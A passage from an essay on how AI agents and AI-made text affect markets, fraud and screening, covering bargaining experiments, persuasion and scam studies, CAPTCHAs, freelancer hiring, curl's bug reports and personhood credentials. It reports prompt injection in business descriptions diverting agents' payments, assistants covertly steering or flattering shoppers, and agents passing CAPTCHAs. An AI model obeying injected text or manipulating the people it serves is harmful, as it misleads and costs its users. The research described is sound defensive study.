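Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle for $65 from Opus and $38 from Haiku. A broader analysis that also accounted for the buyer's model found that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Anthropic warns that these differences may overstate the effect of bargaining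 skill, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising deals.

Owners could do little to make up for a weak agent. Some told theirs to bargain hard, but this had no detectable effect on whether their goods sold or on what they paid for purchases. These owners did sell at higher prices, but nearly all of the difference came from starting with higher asking prices. An agent that knew its owner's tastes could still make a poor purchase, as when one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

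The employees hardly seemed to notice which agent had served them worse. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They saw the results of all the markets without knowing which models had produced them, and 17 preferred their results from Opus while 11 preferred those from Haiku.

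Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. A standard test could have ruled out chance only if at least 20 of the 28 employees had preferred Opus, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. Gaps of two or three dollars are also easy to overlook, and people might look more closely when selling a car. But these employees could compare results side by side, while an ordinary customer who gets $38 for a bicycle has no way to learn that another agent would have got $65.

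The result gives some reason to doubt that competition will discipline bad agents. It also supports the suspicion that a cheap agent leaves its owner worse off when it negotiates against a better one. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though the goods in the two groups were not identical.

The participants were volunteers from a company that makes AI agents, and they traded with colleagues, who had little reason to cheat. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the more capable one negotiates better deals.

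### Agents among dishonest sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), nearly all at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which cheating was possible for *Magentic Marketplace*. They invented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and gave each customer and business an AI agent. If a customer wanted a particular dish and outdoor seating, for example, the customer's agent had to find a restaurant with both and pay as little as possible.

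If the dish usually costs $10, the simulation values a meal that meets all the customer's requirements at $20 and a meal that misses any of them at nothing. She ends up $11 better off if she pays $9 for a meal that meets them all, but $7 worse off if she pays $7 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she required.

When the simulation gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, the leading commercial models did worse, but still better than a customer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dish and didn't check for outdoor seating. This supports Shahidi and colleagues' hope that agents will save people much of the work of searching.

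But when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. So an agent that could bargain with dozens of landlords at once is not much use until it can also tell which ones are worth contacting.

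The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, which gave the fastest business an advantage of roughly 10 to 30 times. The customer loses nothing if the offers are equally good, but sellers would learn that a quick reply wins more business than a low price. A builder who answers messages after work would lose to a firm whose agent answers within a second. He would need his own agent to stay in business, even if his work was better and nobody had attacked him.

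To test whether AI models could be manipulated, Bansal and colleagues let some businesses use their descriptions to claim awards they had not won, invent happy customers, or spread fear about competitors. Other businesses used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions to an AI in text that it would read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

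These results count against a simple version of premise 5, that the burden of defence is heavier for people than for machines. Some machines were fooled by the same false awards and invented reviews that work on people, and followed hidden instructions that a person would ignore. But the simulation had no customer reviews or refunds, and its agents learned nothing between purchases. In a real market, a dishonest restaurant would collect bad reviews, and an agent could learn to avoid it. Newer models may also choose better than these, which date from 2025.

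### Advisers that serve the seller

In both markets the agents tried to serve their owners. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) instead tested an AI assistant that promoted sponsored products to people shopping in a simulated online store. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), fewer than one in four shoppers noticed that the assistant was steering them, and labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce its influence.

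Noticing that an assistant is steering them may not be enough to protect people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people correctly recognized the steering and often chose the promoted product anyway. That isn't always foolish, since a promoted product may still be good. But it weakens the idea that disclosure alone will protect customers from the agents that platforms provide.

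People seem to follow machine advice readily even when more is at stake. In a trial of 6,474 people, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. That was reasonable if the advice was good, but a chatbot serving someone else's interests would benefit just as much from people's readiness to follow it.

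### Warnings before and during a conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence that people can be protected from persuasion by AI. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a four-sentence warning that such systems can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

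Without the warning, people's views moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the AI's position. The warning cut that change by about 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the AI would argue gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not measurably reduce trust in AI in general.

If a warning worked equally well against the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would reduce their effect from about 13 points to about 7, roughly what a professional canvasser achieved. This is a guess, because the studies used different topics and models. Orchinik and Rand's paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and they did not test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate arguments or how long it keeps working. Someone other than the persuader also has to deliver the warning, since a fraudster posing as a grandson will not disclose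 that he is using a machine.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a system in which a separate AI reads a user's conversation with an assistant as it happens and warns the user of manipulation. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them and favouring certain brands. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without help, and 53.7% when an animated dog warned them as the manipulation occurred.

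Three other versions of the help had no effect that could be distinguished from chance. Two briefed people about the tactics beforehand, and the third gave the same timely warnings but made people write a response before continuing. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't contradict Orchinik and Rand's success with an advance warning.

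Few people in any group recognised the manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They were especially poor at recognising flattery, flagging 4% of it and following 77% of the recommendations that came with it. Like ringing back on a known number, the timely warnings made people more resistant to manipulation but no better at detecting it.

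This protection has drawbacks. A monitor has to read everything its owner discusses with an assistant, including her health and finances. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open model partly so that the monitor could one day run on the owner's device and keep these conversations private. They also note that people get used to repeated warnings and begin to ignore them, so a monitor that warns too often may fail to protect its owner.

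Warning people during a scam call has been less successful. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 30 of 60 participants received one AI warning while following a simulated voice scam. They became slightly more suspicious than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. The paper concludes that a single warning cannot sustain resistance through a carefully staged fraud. That may be true, but reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 250 people in each group.

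People may also reject help from a protective AI agent, even if it is free and effective. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found that AI assistance made people significantly better at identifying scam messages, especially the kinds they struggled to spot alone, such as fake job offers. Participants under 25 were the worst at spotting fake job offers but valued the assistance least. The paper suggests that they were overconfident.

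### Training people to spot scams

People can use what they learned in training without a machine during an attack, so training would help even those who have no agent. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a mobile game that takes about 15 minutes and teaches the tactics behind common scams, such as false urgency and appeals to authority. They randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play the game, receive a set of awareness videos and safety tips, or play an unrelated game. Everyone then judged ten realistic scenarios, five of them scams and five genuine.

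People who had played the scam game identified more scams than either of the other groups, and the benefit was still visible 21 days later. However, the researchers followed up with only the game and video groups, so the later result lacks an untrained group for comparison. The test also used imaginary offers and participants who knew to look for scams, whereas a real scammer who frightens people into acting within minutes doesn't remind them to look for one.

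The training also made people more reluctant to accept some genuine offers, such as discounts and cashback rewards, immediately after the game or the videos. This is a mild form of wrongful refusal, in which an honest shop loses a sale and the customer misses a bargain. After 21 days the reluctance had faded but most of the skill remained, which is much better than a permanent trade-off between safety and trust. But if new scams required fresh training every few weeks, the reluctance might never have time to fade.

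### Whether machines are easier to protect than people

Evaluating premise 5 requires comparing how well people and machines learn from the same attacks. No experiment has yet done this, but some results allow a rough comparison. GPT-4o sent much of its customers' money to dishonest restaurants, while GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, mostly did not. A customer could gain that protection by switching models, without learning anything herself. By contrast, training a million people for 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, and they might need to repeat it.

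Yet people are easier to protect from persuasion than the premise suggests. Reading four sentences removed about half of the effect of an AI's political arguments. Buterin wants people to have loyal AI on their own devices, and households might most like to use models that can run there. But GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which are small enough to run on a good personal computer, were among the easiest models to mislead. Small models will improve, but so will sellers' tactics, and a household that wants privacy may have to accept weaker protection.

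Because the stakes in nearly all of these studies were low, the results could overstate or understate how vulnerable people are. People probably guard their pensions more carefully than a £1 bonus or a political opinion. But an attacker who is after a pension will also spend more than 14 minutes on the attempt, and may already have details of the victim's family. Real fraudsters can also try thousands of people and pursue only those who respond, whereas the experiments report averages over everyone.

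It is also uncertain how much worse the results would be with far more capable machines. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead seems to have come mostly from the volume of its claims, and an AI that writes 294 words in under a second already writes faster than anyone can read. A more capable model could therefore gain little by writing more, and would have to choose better arguments or build a lasting relationship. The only evidence here on relationships comes from one week with 22 people. Reading speed does not limit bargaining agents in the same way, because they deal with other machines, which can read as fast as their opponents write. If capability matters more in bargaining, an unaided person would be at the greatest disadvantage in setting prices and terms, where even the employees in Project Deal could not reliably tell a good result from a bad one.

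## What it costs honest people when institutions screen out machines

A household can hang up on a suspicious caller, but websites, employers and software projects have to deal with thousands of strangers, so most of these institutions rely on screening. The first test takes honest people a few seconds, and machines fail it. Then machines become able to pass it, or somebody hires people to pass it for the machines. The institution adds a harder test, and honest people either spend longer on it or fail it.

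These invented figures show one round of the process at a website that receives 1,000 requests for new accounts, half of them from machines:

| Situation | People admitted | People refused | Machines admitted | Human share of new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, weak machines | 475 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Easy test, better machines | 475 | 25 | 425 | 53% |
| Harder test, better machines | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |

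The harder test keeps out most of the machines, but the site now refuses four times as many people. Its staff notice the machine accounts because of their spam but seldom hear from people who gave up on the test, so they are likely to make it stricter than they would if they saw both kinds of mistake. Retrying is also easier for a machine. A program with a 10% chance of passing each time has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, while a person may leave after the second failure.

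The escalation doesn't have to go on forever. A shop that turns away too many customers loses money and may decide to put up with some spam. An institution can also stop checking whether a visitor is a machine and require something else, such as payment or a good record.

### Two decades of CAPTCHAs

The longest record of this process comes from the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a website sets to check that a visitor is human. Computer scientists proposed it in 2003, arguing that either programs would fail the puzzles or someone would make progress on a hard problem in AI by writing a program that passed them. Websites needed programs to fail, but mostly people wrote programs that passed.

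*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) traces the history of reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA service, which Google bought in 2009. It first asked people to read distorted text, but by 2014 programs could do this with over 99% accuracy. Google had meanwhile started using photographs from its street maps. In 2014 it introduced version 2, in which visitors tick a box while the service examines their cookies and behaviour. Only those who look suspicious get a picture puzzle. By 2016 researchers had beaten both the box and the puzzles. Version 3, released in 2018, can score visitors in the background, and a year later researchers reported a program that fooled its scoring 97% of the time.

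In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds found on popular websites, then compared the workers' results with those of the best published automated attacks.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick-box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
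| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison in the table is only approximate. The figures for programs come from earlier papers and may reflect easier versions of the puzzles. For distorted text, the human figure is the rate at which people shown the same image agreed with one another, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. Even so, programs had at least matched people on every type of puzzle with a published attack, so by 2023 these tests no longer separated people from programs by ability.

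Older people took longer to solve the puzzles. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, which would make a 70-year-old about 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started the task (30%) abandoned it despite being paid. Those who thought they were testing a form for creating accounts were 120% more likely to leave than those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Some may have left because filling in ten forms was dull, and a real customer would want the account more, so these results don't mean that a shop would lose 30% of its buyers.

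Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA version 2 to a real service at their university. Over 13 months, more than 3,600 people encountered it while creating accounts or recovering passwords, without knowing they were in a study. On average, they took 1.85 seconds to tick the box and 10.4 seconds to complete the picture challenge. Most were students, who are probably faster than the general population.

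The same paper estimates from these times that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, about 497 million on the old distorted text and 322 million on version 2. Both figures assume 100 million puzzles a day, a rate that dates from 2010. Use has probably grown since then, so the true total could be much higher.

A total like that is a poor measure of how hard life is for any one person. Someone who took version 2 once a day, at the average of 3.53 seconds, would lose about 21 minutes a year. This is a nuisance, but it would have to grow many times over to make the internet hard to navigate. The loss of privacy may matter more. The tick-box works largely by tracking people, so anyone who deletes their cookies to protect their privacy looks more like a machine and is more likely to be given the picture test.

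Searles and colleagues conclude that reCAPTCHA version 2 provides no real security and that its true purpose is to collect tracking data and free image labels. They have good evidence that a determined attacker could get past it, since in the 2016 attack one internet address could pass more than 50,000 tick-boxes a day. But even a weak test stops people who won't make the effort to get around it, and Google may have changed its checks since then. Their estimate that the tracking cookies were worth $888 billion is hard to believe, because it counts a new cookie at its full lifetime value for every puzzle solved.

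### What machines can pass now

Newer puzzles held up better for a while. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested general-purpose AI agents on puzzles that required them to drag, slide, count or click in sequence. The best agents did far worse than people, with a success rate of around 40% according to *CaptchaMind* (2026). If a site allowed five independent attempts, an agent that good would get in 92% of the time. The 40% describes agents from spring 2025, so it probably understates what agents can do in late 2026. *CaptchaMind* also supplies 16,000 computer-generated puzzles for training models to solve them, which shows how quickly a new design can become training material.

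Such benchmarks are meant to help make AI agents useful, not to help spammers. *Open CaptchaWorld* treats CAPTCHAs as a major obstacle to useful agents, and for an agent's owner they are. If a disabled man sends an agent to book a train ticket and the railway's website blocks it, the site has refused an honest customer.

A *proof-of-work page* avoids this problem by testing the visitor's device instead of the visitor. Before the site loads, the browser has to find a number that a standard formula scrambles into a result starting with a set number of zeros. The only way to find one is to guess. If the result is written in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits, each extra zero makes the search sixteen times longer, and five zeros take about a million guesses on average.

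At 500,000 guesses a second, a laptop would need about two seconds to find five zeros. An old phone a tenth as fast would need 21. A company copying a million pages would use about 580 hours of computing time, which would cost $29 at five cents an hour. A million human visitors would together wait the same 580 hours. These speeds and prices are invented, but they show the method's weakness. It takes up people's time, while a company running machines only has to pay for electricity, which is worth much less. Sites can reduce the waiting by keeping a record of browsers that have already passed, though a copying program can keep that record too. The pages can't distinguish a person from a program that completes the calculation, and are best suited to slowing down programs that would otherwise overwhelm a small site.

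Identity checks are harder to beat than earlier tests that took a few seconds, but they require people to give up their anonymity. A site may ask visitors for a phone number, a photo of their passport or a live picture of their face, on the theory that a fraudster will struggle to supply thousands of them. Honest visitors have to hand over information that the site could lose or misuse, and someone without a passport may not get in at all.

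### Job applications after ChatGPT

A careful job application is also a test, because it takes effort to write. The economist Michael Spence described such *signalling* in 1973. A demanding task can reveal ability if able people find it easier, since only they will think it worth doing.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened when job applications became easier to write. It uses records of about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post tasks and workers send a short written proposal with a price. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job. It gave no credit for tailoring to text that a worker had copied from another of their own applications.

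| What Galdin and Silbert observed | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time spent reading the post and applying | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a clearly better-tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of a clearly better reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

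"Clearly better" here means one standard deviation higher, and the dollar figure is the price cut that would have raised a worker's chance of being hired by the same amount. The later figures, except for the number of applications, cover only jobs posted from late March 2024.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and those with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterward, time spent on the application still predicted the rating but the proposals didn't, so employers could no longer use them to identify careful workers. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

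Employers appear to have relied more on reputation instead, which is sensible but hard on newcomers, who have none. Workers who had never been hired on the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% after it, so more people needed to prove themselves just as written proposals became less useful for doing so.

Employers still filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. AI may have made many of the workers better at coding, which would hide some of the harm from worse hiring.

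To isolate that harm, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about workers from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The largest fall, 24%, was among able workers who also needed higher pay. Average wages fell 5%, but the combined gains of workers and employers fell only 1%. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers.

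Those changes in hiring come from a simulation. The model infers each worker's ability from their price and effort, and it assumes that proposals became worthless, but in the real data a better-tailored proposal kept more than half its value. The simulated employers also can't replace proposals with a new test of ability, as real employers can. The 19% is therefore better read as an estimate of how much careful writing used to help able workers than as a measurement of AI's effect on them.

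A replacement test would take up applicants' time. Employers on the site seriously considered about 17 applications per job in the later period, compared with 12 before. If an employer asked all 17 applicants for a half-hour sample of work, they would spend eight and a half hours on it in total, and 16 of them would get nothing in return. The average winning bid was $108. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts as one alternative, which would let employers learn about workers on the job. Employers would then pay for each test, so they might run fewer of them.

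### The curl project

Employers can choose when to invite applications, but a software project that asks strangers to report security flaws has to read whatever arrives. One such project is curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, with many billions of installations. In April 2019 the project set up a *bug bounty*, which pays people who find flaws, with help from the company HackerOne. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the scheme would stop on January 31, 2026.

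Language models have made it easy to write a vulnerability report that looks expert but is false. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg dissects one that cited a nonexistent function and described a crash that had never happened. A polished report takes longer to dismiss than a clumsy one. Stenberg describes the burnout of having to say "This isn't real" many times a day.

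He tried milder measures first. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a question asking whether people had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, but ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that one person he had ridiculed said it had ruined their professional life. In one week of January, as Stenberg (2026) recorded in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described genuine bugs, but none described a security flaw, and the team took a good while to establish that.

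When curl ended the bounty, honest researchers lost their pay along with everyone else. It is unclear whether this achieved much. The false reports did disappear, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to March, when curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne after a short absence. But in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg gives most of the credit to better AI tools, since many other projects had noticed the same improvement.

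Good reports turned out to be a heavier load than bad ones. By May they were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg also says in the post that, for the first time in his life, his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. In October the project received about ten a day for a time, as he reported in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The team needs between hours and days to assess each report, and the better ones take longer. At only three hours each, ten reports a day would require 30 hours of skilled work daily.

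People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. His *ignore the slop* (2026) explains that he can't, because the AI-made reports are typically accurate and leaving a real flaw open because a machine found it would endanger curl's users. Screening reports by whether they came from a person or a machine was no longer useful. The project lacked people to check the reports, as Catalini and colleagues would have predicted.

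So curl changed its rules for everybody. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that since October 26, anyone reporting a flaw of low or medium severity must do so in public, where outsiders can help assess it. Attackers can read the reports too, but Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, argues in Elektroniktidningen that secrecy is pointless when anyone with a common tool could find the same flaw the next day. curl also limits each contributor to two unfinished code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. A careful programmer with three good repairs must now hold one back because other people send changes they don't understand.

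In November an Anthropic scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed security flaws in a single email. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic rated 44 of them low in severity and one medium, and that many came with suggested repairs. If curl has a limited stock of old flaws, the number of reports should eventually fall, and billions of installations will be safer. That would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, in which more effort favours defenders once few flaws remain. In the meantime, a handful of maintainers must handle the reports.

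### Proving that someone is a person

Stenberg's bans failed because a banned person could come back under another name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for preventing this with a *personhood credential*, which lets someone prove to a website that she is a real person without saying who she is.

In one possible design, an issuer such as a passport office checks that she is a person and hasn't had a credential before. Her phone creates a long secret number, k, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list without ever learning k. When she visits a website, her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the phone holds the secret behind some entry on the list without revealing which one. It also sends a pseudonym, H(k, site), computed from her secret and the site's name using a formula, H, that nobody can practically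 reverse.

She has the same pseudonym every time she returns to a site, so the site can limit her to one account, or ban her and keep her from rejoining under another name. Each site gets a different pseudonym, so two sites cannot compare records to discover that they share a visitor. She could also lend the credential to her AI agent, so that a railway's website could accept the agent as acting for one real customer.

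A credential would save only a modest amount of time. Three and a half seconds of CAPTCHA a day adds up to about three and a half hours over ten years, and an hour's visit to a passport office to get one would use up more than a quarter of that. Privacy is a better reason to want a credential, if the alternative is to send a passport photograph to every site that asks. Credentials also wouldn't solve every problem of this kind, because they show that there is a person behind a message but not that the person wrote it, understands it or means well. The freelancers with AI-written proposals were real people, and so, presumably, were most of those who sent curl its accurate reports.

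People could also sell their credentials. Like a charge per message, the price would deter spammers more than careful fraudsters. At $20 per credential, 100,000 accounts would cost a spammer $2 million, but a fraudster who needs only one would pay the $20. Sellers risk a permanent ban from any site where the buyer misbehaves, but a poor person who never uses those sites has little to lose.

Theft is harder to deal with. If a criminal copies the secret from a woman's phone, websites will ban her for what he does. The issuer could cancel the old secret and give her a new one, but a new secret brings new pseudonyms, so anyone with a ban would have a reason to claim a theft and start again. If the issuer guards against this by making replacement difficult, it will leave some victims locked out.

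Screening would do the most serious harm to people who cannot get a credential. In a country of 50 million adults, an issuer that reached 99% of them would still leave out half a million, probably including many who are homeless, very old or without papers. A government could also withhold credentials from its opponents. Several issuers would protect against both problems, but if five of them worked independently, one person could collect five credentials and open five accounts on the same site.

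Some versions already exist. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has offered one since 2023 and scans people's irises to prevent anyone from signing up twice. Adler and Hitzig both listed OpenAI as an affiliation on their paper, a connection readers may want to take into account. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans there in March 2024. The European Union instead requires its member states to offer people a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet can prove a single fact, such as that its holder is over 18, but it starts from an official identity, so it doesn't help people who lack one. Both systems are voluntary, but will remain so in practice only while enough websites accept visitors who don't use them.

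## What fraud costs and who pays for protection

Crime statistics count what criminals take, so they leave out the time people spend on CAPTCHAs and identity checks. A few researchers have tried to measure both and found protection often costs more than the crime.

### What society loses and what criminals gain

Britain's Ministry of Defence asked for a study of this kind because sceptics thought earlier estimates had hyped cybercrime. In 2012, Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, separated direct losses, indirect costs and defence costs, and grouped crimes by how far computers had changed them. Their 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, gives these rough yearly costs for a typical citizen:

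| What the citizen pays for | Cost a year, in euros or dollars |
|---|---|
| Tax fraud, welfare fraud and other old crimes that now involve computers | low hundreds |
| Payment fraud and similar crimes whose methods computers have transformed | tens |
| New crimes that depend on computers | tenths of one (tens of cents) |
| Defence against the last two kinds of crime | tens |

Defence therefore costs about as much as payment fraud, and perhaps a hundred times as much as the new crimes. But "tens of dollars" could mean $20 or $90. Clayton (2020), a co-author of both studies, put the 2012 figure for defence at about $100 a person and said the second study found much the same. With figures this rough, defence costs could have doubled or halved between the studies without anyone being able to tell. They are therefore weak evidence for or against premise 4, that defence costs grow faster than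 incomes and defensive tools.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that it would be rational to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) asked how much people would lose if they had no defences at all. The question matters because spending on defence can be sensible even when it exceeds the remaining losses. In one version of the Gordon-Loeb model, a woman facing an expected loss of $10,000 could sensibly spend $460 to reduce it to $100, which is 4.6 times what she would still lose. The better argument for policing is that arresting one gang protects everyone it would have attacked, while an antivirus program protects one computer.

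Spam is even more lopsided. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar they received. An earlier version (Reiley and Rao, 2012) calculates that this ratio is three times as high as for car theft and at least a hundred times as high as for pollution from cars.

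The revenue estimate relies on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. The costs include filtering services, the time people spend deleting spam, and servers with more than five times the capacity that email would otherwise need, according to a passage of the paper in the New Statesman. The $20 billion is a worldwide cost in that passage but an American cost in the abstract. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, puts spammers' gains at around $300 million, which would reduce the ratio of costs to gains to about 67 to one.

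Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, uses a smaller case to show how much these ratios depend on guesses. One campaign sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage, or ten times the sales. If only 0.1% had got through the filters, the lost time would have been worth about the same as the sales.

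Even at $20 billion, spam cost only about $64 a year for each American, and people kept using email. A defence can waste far more than criminals gain and still leave life easy to navigate. Some people are harmed more than the average, though. In *The surprising economics of spam* (Wood, 2012), Rao says that filters sometimes remove legitimate messages. Someone whose filter removes an employer's reply could lose much more than $64 and might never find out.

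### Advice that takes more time than it saves

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used the same kind of arithmetic to defend people who ignore security advice. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so a precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day uses more time than the attack.

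Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults then online. If they had all spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would have been worth $15.9 billion, more than 250 times the losses. Other security advice was no more worthwhile. Using a different password for every site would have meant remembering nearly four times as many passwords. Herley also knew of no case in which a browser's warning about a faulty security certificate had saved anyone from harm.

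He thinks the advice has some use, but that most of it costs more than it is worth. However, his comparison leaves out the losses that people's existing precautions prevent.

Losses have also grown since 2009. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from phishing and spoofing at $216 million, or about 80 cents for each of some 270 million American adults. At Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour, that equals a little over three minutes of each adult's time a year, so his conclusion would still hold. But phishing is often only the first step in a fraud that the FBI counts under another heading. Losses from all internet crime came to $20.9 billion, or about $77 per adult, which equals more than five hours a year. No single precaution could prevent all of these losses, but security advice can now take more time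 and still be worth following.

The best advice is probably short and about large losses. In 2025, about 725 people told the FBI they had lost a total of $311.8 million, an average of $430,000 each, in scams where a courier collects gold or cash. If every American adult spent ten seconds a year reading that real officials never send couriers to collect people's savings, the time spent would be worth about $11 million. The warning would be worthwhile if it prevented one in 29 of these losses.

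Advice to restore one's privacy online is harder to justify this way. The argument is that most people have been safe from elaborate scams because researching each target took too much effort. AI could now connect a photograph on one site with a location on another, then write a message that mentions last night's concert. The advice is therefore to remove personal information from social media, and perhaps to change browser and email provider too. If this took someone 20 hours, the time would be worth $290, nearly four times the average yearly loss to all internet crime. Removing half the information may achieve very little, because the other half could be enough for a convincing message and friends may keep posting about the person.

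Each person has to act on such advice individually. A phone company can protect millions of people at once by blocking a fraudulent number, and a social network can do the same by hiding its users' locations by default. People with particular reason to fear an attack, such as those being stalked, may still find the 20 hours worthwhile.

### What victims report

The FBI's losses have risen steeply over five years:

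| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

The number of complaints rose by only 27% over the same period, from about 792,000 to just over a million. Most of the increase therefore came from larger losses per complaint, which rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Investment fraud accounts for $8.6 billion of the 2025 total. The Federal Trade Commission also ranks investment scams first, at $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The two figures should not be added together because some victims complain to both agencies.

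Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it is hard to blame AI for the whole trend. AI may still have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off.

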